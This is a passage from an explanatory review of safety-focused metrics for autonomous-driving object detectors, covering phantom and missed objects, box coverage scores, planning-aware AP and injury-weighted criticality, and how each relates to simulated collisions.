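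The low confidence threshold has the opposite effect on the percentages, because it admits many weak phantoms that a car's software might discard. In the driving simulations by Schreier and colleagues, the planner received only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3 that the tracker had followed for four frames in a row. The frame rate probably matters too. Argoverse 2 has ten annotated frames a second, compared with two in nuScenes, so many more brief phantoms show up in it. CenterPoint alone produces 108,054 phantom cars on Argoverse 2, of which 372 are critical.

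The narrower filter also complicates the team's argument that MDR identifies dangers that older measures do not. In its support, 42% of the 3,237 missed objects in nuScenes with an MDR above 3 never had a TTC below two seconds. But MDR's correlation with an older measure of required braking, which ignores the object's acceleration, rises from 0.30 with the ellipses to 0.68 with the narrower filter. Much of the apparent difference between the two measures may therefore come from objects that the car was never going to hit. Even without the narrower filter, FSR has a correlation of 0.89 with the older braking measure, and it mainly adds the duration of the error.

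### Why the scores can't replace driving tests

Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors that deserve a closer look, not for certifying that a detector is safe. A recorded car can't react to the detector's mistakes, whereas a real planner might compensate for an error or make it worse. The scores also depend on how the team matches boxes to objects. If a detector places a car 2.1 metres from its true position, beyond the limit of 2 metres, the car counts as missed and may get a high MDR, even though a planner would still receive a box close to the right place and might avoid the car without difficulty.

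*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* found, more generally, that scores on recorded data were even more weakly related to driving performance in simulation than earlier studies had found.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) altered the detector's output directly and observed how a simulated car's adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking responded. Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and in 72.6% of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

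Such phantoms would have low FSR values. Even one that required braking at 6.5 metres per second squared for the full 0.3 seconds would have an FSR of about 2.0, below the critical threshold. In nuScenes, a phantom this brief could fall between two annotated frames and get no score. A developer who looked only at the highest FSR values would miss the kind of phantom that caused most of the emergency braking in this simulation.

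How long an object went undetected mattered, and MDR does not measure this. When the car in front went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds, the self-driving car hit it in 27.3% of motorway runs, compared with none when detection was normal. Once the car reappeared in the detections, the emergency braking system treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The 27.3% figure covers every gap longer than 0.4 seconds, so it doesn't show how dangerous the shortest ones were. Ganiuly and colleagues deliberately used simple controllers and a basic tracker, and a tracker that keeps lost objects for longer would bridge some of the gaps.

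Two suggested measures are requiring an obstacle to persist briefly before emergency braking begins and slowing down when detections become unstable. Like a tracker's rule for accepting new objects, the first measure can filter out brief false detections but delays the response to real obstacles.

### Boxes that cover the object

A detector can also find an object but place the box so that part of the object sticks out. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) propose a score for this error in *USC* ("uncompromising spatial constraints"). The score measures whether the predicted box fully covers the real object as seen from the car.

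The score has two parts. The first, IoGT, is the share of the real object that the predicted box covers in a flat view from the car, like a photograph. But a box that is too far away can still cover the object in that view if it is large enough. The second part, the average distance ratio (ADR), therefore compares distances on the ground for the nearest, leftmost and rightmost corners:

$$\text{USC} = \text{IoGT}\times\text{ADR},\qquad \text{ADR} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{3}\frac{g_j}{\max(p_j,\ g_j)}\right)^{1/3}$$

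where $g_j$ is the distance to a corner of the real object and $p_j$ the distance to the matching corner of the predicted box.

If three corners of a car are 10, 11 and 12 metres away and the detector places each a metre too far, ADR is the cube root of 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13, or 0.92. If the box covers 90% of the car in the flat view, USC is 0.83. If the detector places the corners a metre too near instead, ADR is 1, and USC is also 1 if the box covers the whole car. IoU could be the same in both cases, but only the box that is too far might lead the planner to drive into the car.

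USC penalizes boxes that are too close or too large only lightly, although they can cause needless braking, and it does not count phantoms or missed objects. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with NDS to get their overall score.

### The check against simulated collisions

To find out whether the score relates to safety, the team simulated a car parking itself while a pedestrian crosses its path. The car brakes fully whenever it detects an object within braking range. The team tested 12 camera-based detectors in 100 runs each, varying the lighting and the pedestrian's type, speed and timing. These runs produced the 0.93 correlation between the combined score and collision rates given in the previous section. USC alone had a correlation of 0.81, about the same as NDS.

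With 12 detectors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score and from about 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS, so the ranking is uncertain. The detectors were also closely related, since ten of them came from further training of PGD, one of the detectors in the study. The average NDS of those ten hardly differed between the two training methods. With so little variation, it was harder to predict collisions from mAP and NDS than in Schreier's more varied study, where AP and NDS did better. The parking test is good evidence that coverage matters when a car brakes for a pedestrian at low speed, but nobody has repeated it with lidar detectors or in ordinary traffic.

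### Training for better coverage

Developers can also train detectors to cover objects more completely. In the same study, the team trained PGD further to minimise a loss that penalises any part of an object outside its box. This raised the average USC from 75.4% to 78.5%, while NDS barely changed, from 50.8% to 50.9%. USC rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for pedestrians, cars and trucks, so most of the improvement must have come from other classes. The retrained detectors with better scores generally caused fewer collisions in the parking simulation.

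In 2026, Liao and colleagues used a different loss, based on a measure they call EC-IoU. It gives each part of the real object the weight

$$\omega = \left(\frac{\rho_c}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\rho$ is that part's distance from the self-driving car, $\rho_c$ the distance to the object's centre and $\alpha$ the strength of the effect. For a car centred 10 metres away, a point on the near side at 8 metres has a weight of 1.56 when $\alpha$ is 2, and a point on the far side at 12 metres has a weight of 0.69. The detector therefore learns to be most accurate about the side that the self-driving car could hit. For PGD, the combined score rose from 64.2% to 65.4%, and mAP also improved slightly.

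The team then added this loss to SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving network. The share of planned paths that led to a collision in nuScenes fell by about 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, although NDS also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. This fits the argument that a less accurate detector can be safer if its errors are less likely to cause a collision.

The evidence is still limited. Each figure averages ten training runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed. The absolute improvement is about one fewer collision per 3,000 planned paths. The test also uses recorded traffic, so neither the self-driving car nor the other road users respond to the new plan.

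### Planning-aware AP

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* builds a similar preference for near boxes into average precision (AP). For visible objects, its planning-aware AP compares box corners instead of centres. It rejects a box if its nearest surface is more than half a metre farther away than the real one, because planners commonly keep a safety margin of about that size.

The paper tests this score in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. The planner received the true boxes with chosen errors added, so no detector was involved. A higher driving score is better.

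| Error added to the true boxes | Ordinary mAP | Planning-aware mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too near | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |
| Headings wrong by 7.5° | 100 | 91.1 | 0.854 |

The result is convincing for nearby objects. Ordinary mAP is the same whether the boxes are too near or too far away. Driving gets worse only when they are too far away, and planning-aware mAP reflects this difference. Placing the boxes slightly too near improved the driving score, presumably because the car kept a larger distance.

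The agreement is much weaker in the last two rows. Moving distant objects barely affected driving but lowered planning-aware mAP to 25.0. A small heading error harmed driving as much as moving the nearby objects too far, yet the score stayed above 90. Planning-aware AP gives the right direction for errors in distance but poorly indicates how much different errors matter. Weighting objects by distance would correct the score for distant objects, while correcting it for heading errors would need a stronger penalty for wrong headings.

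### Object criticality and the severity of a crash

*Object criticality for safer navigation* proposes scoring objects by importance while the car is driving, whereas the scores so far rate a detector after it has run. Each detected object gets a criticality from 0 to 1 that combines its distance from the car, whether their paths could cross, and the time until a collision. The software can then discard boxes with low criticality before planning.

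On ten nuScenes sequences, discarding boxes with low criticality lowered the median PKL of one detector from 22.7 to 9.0, so the plans came closer to those based on the true boxes. Results for a second detector, whose plans were already good, hardly changed. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same ten sequences, which probably makes the improvement larger than it would be on other sequences.

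The researchers also tried keeping every box with high criticality, regardless of the detector's confidence. This raised the first detector's median PKL to 27.3, because many of the extra boxes contained no real object. In one scene, however, it restored a real bus that the usual confidence threshold had removed. The researchers note that PKL doesn't measure safety directly, and they suggest checking whether the planned path overlaps any real vehicle. They have not yet tested a compromise in which the required confidence falls gradually as criticality rises.

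Criticality does not measure how badly a collision would injure the people involved. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that multiplies a criticality based largely on TTC by the expected severity of injury. For a pedestrian, a statistical model of real accidents estimates severity from the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. A missed pedestrian and a missed lorry can have very different weights in this score, even when MDR is the same for both.

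EPSM also counts the most dangerous miss in a scene 16 times and the next most dangerous four times, so that many correct detections can't outweigh one serious error. These multipliers, like the thresholds for MDR and FSR, are a judgement. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the score on simulated accidents and found errors that ordinary measures had missed.
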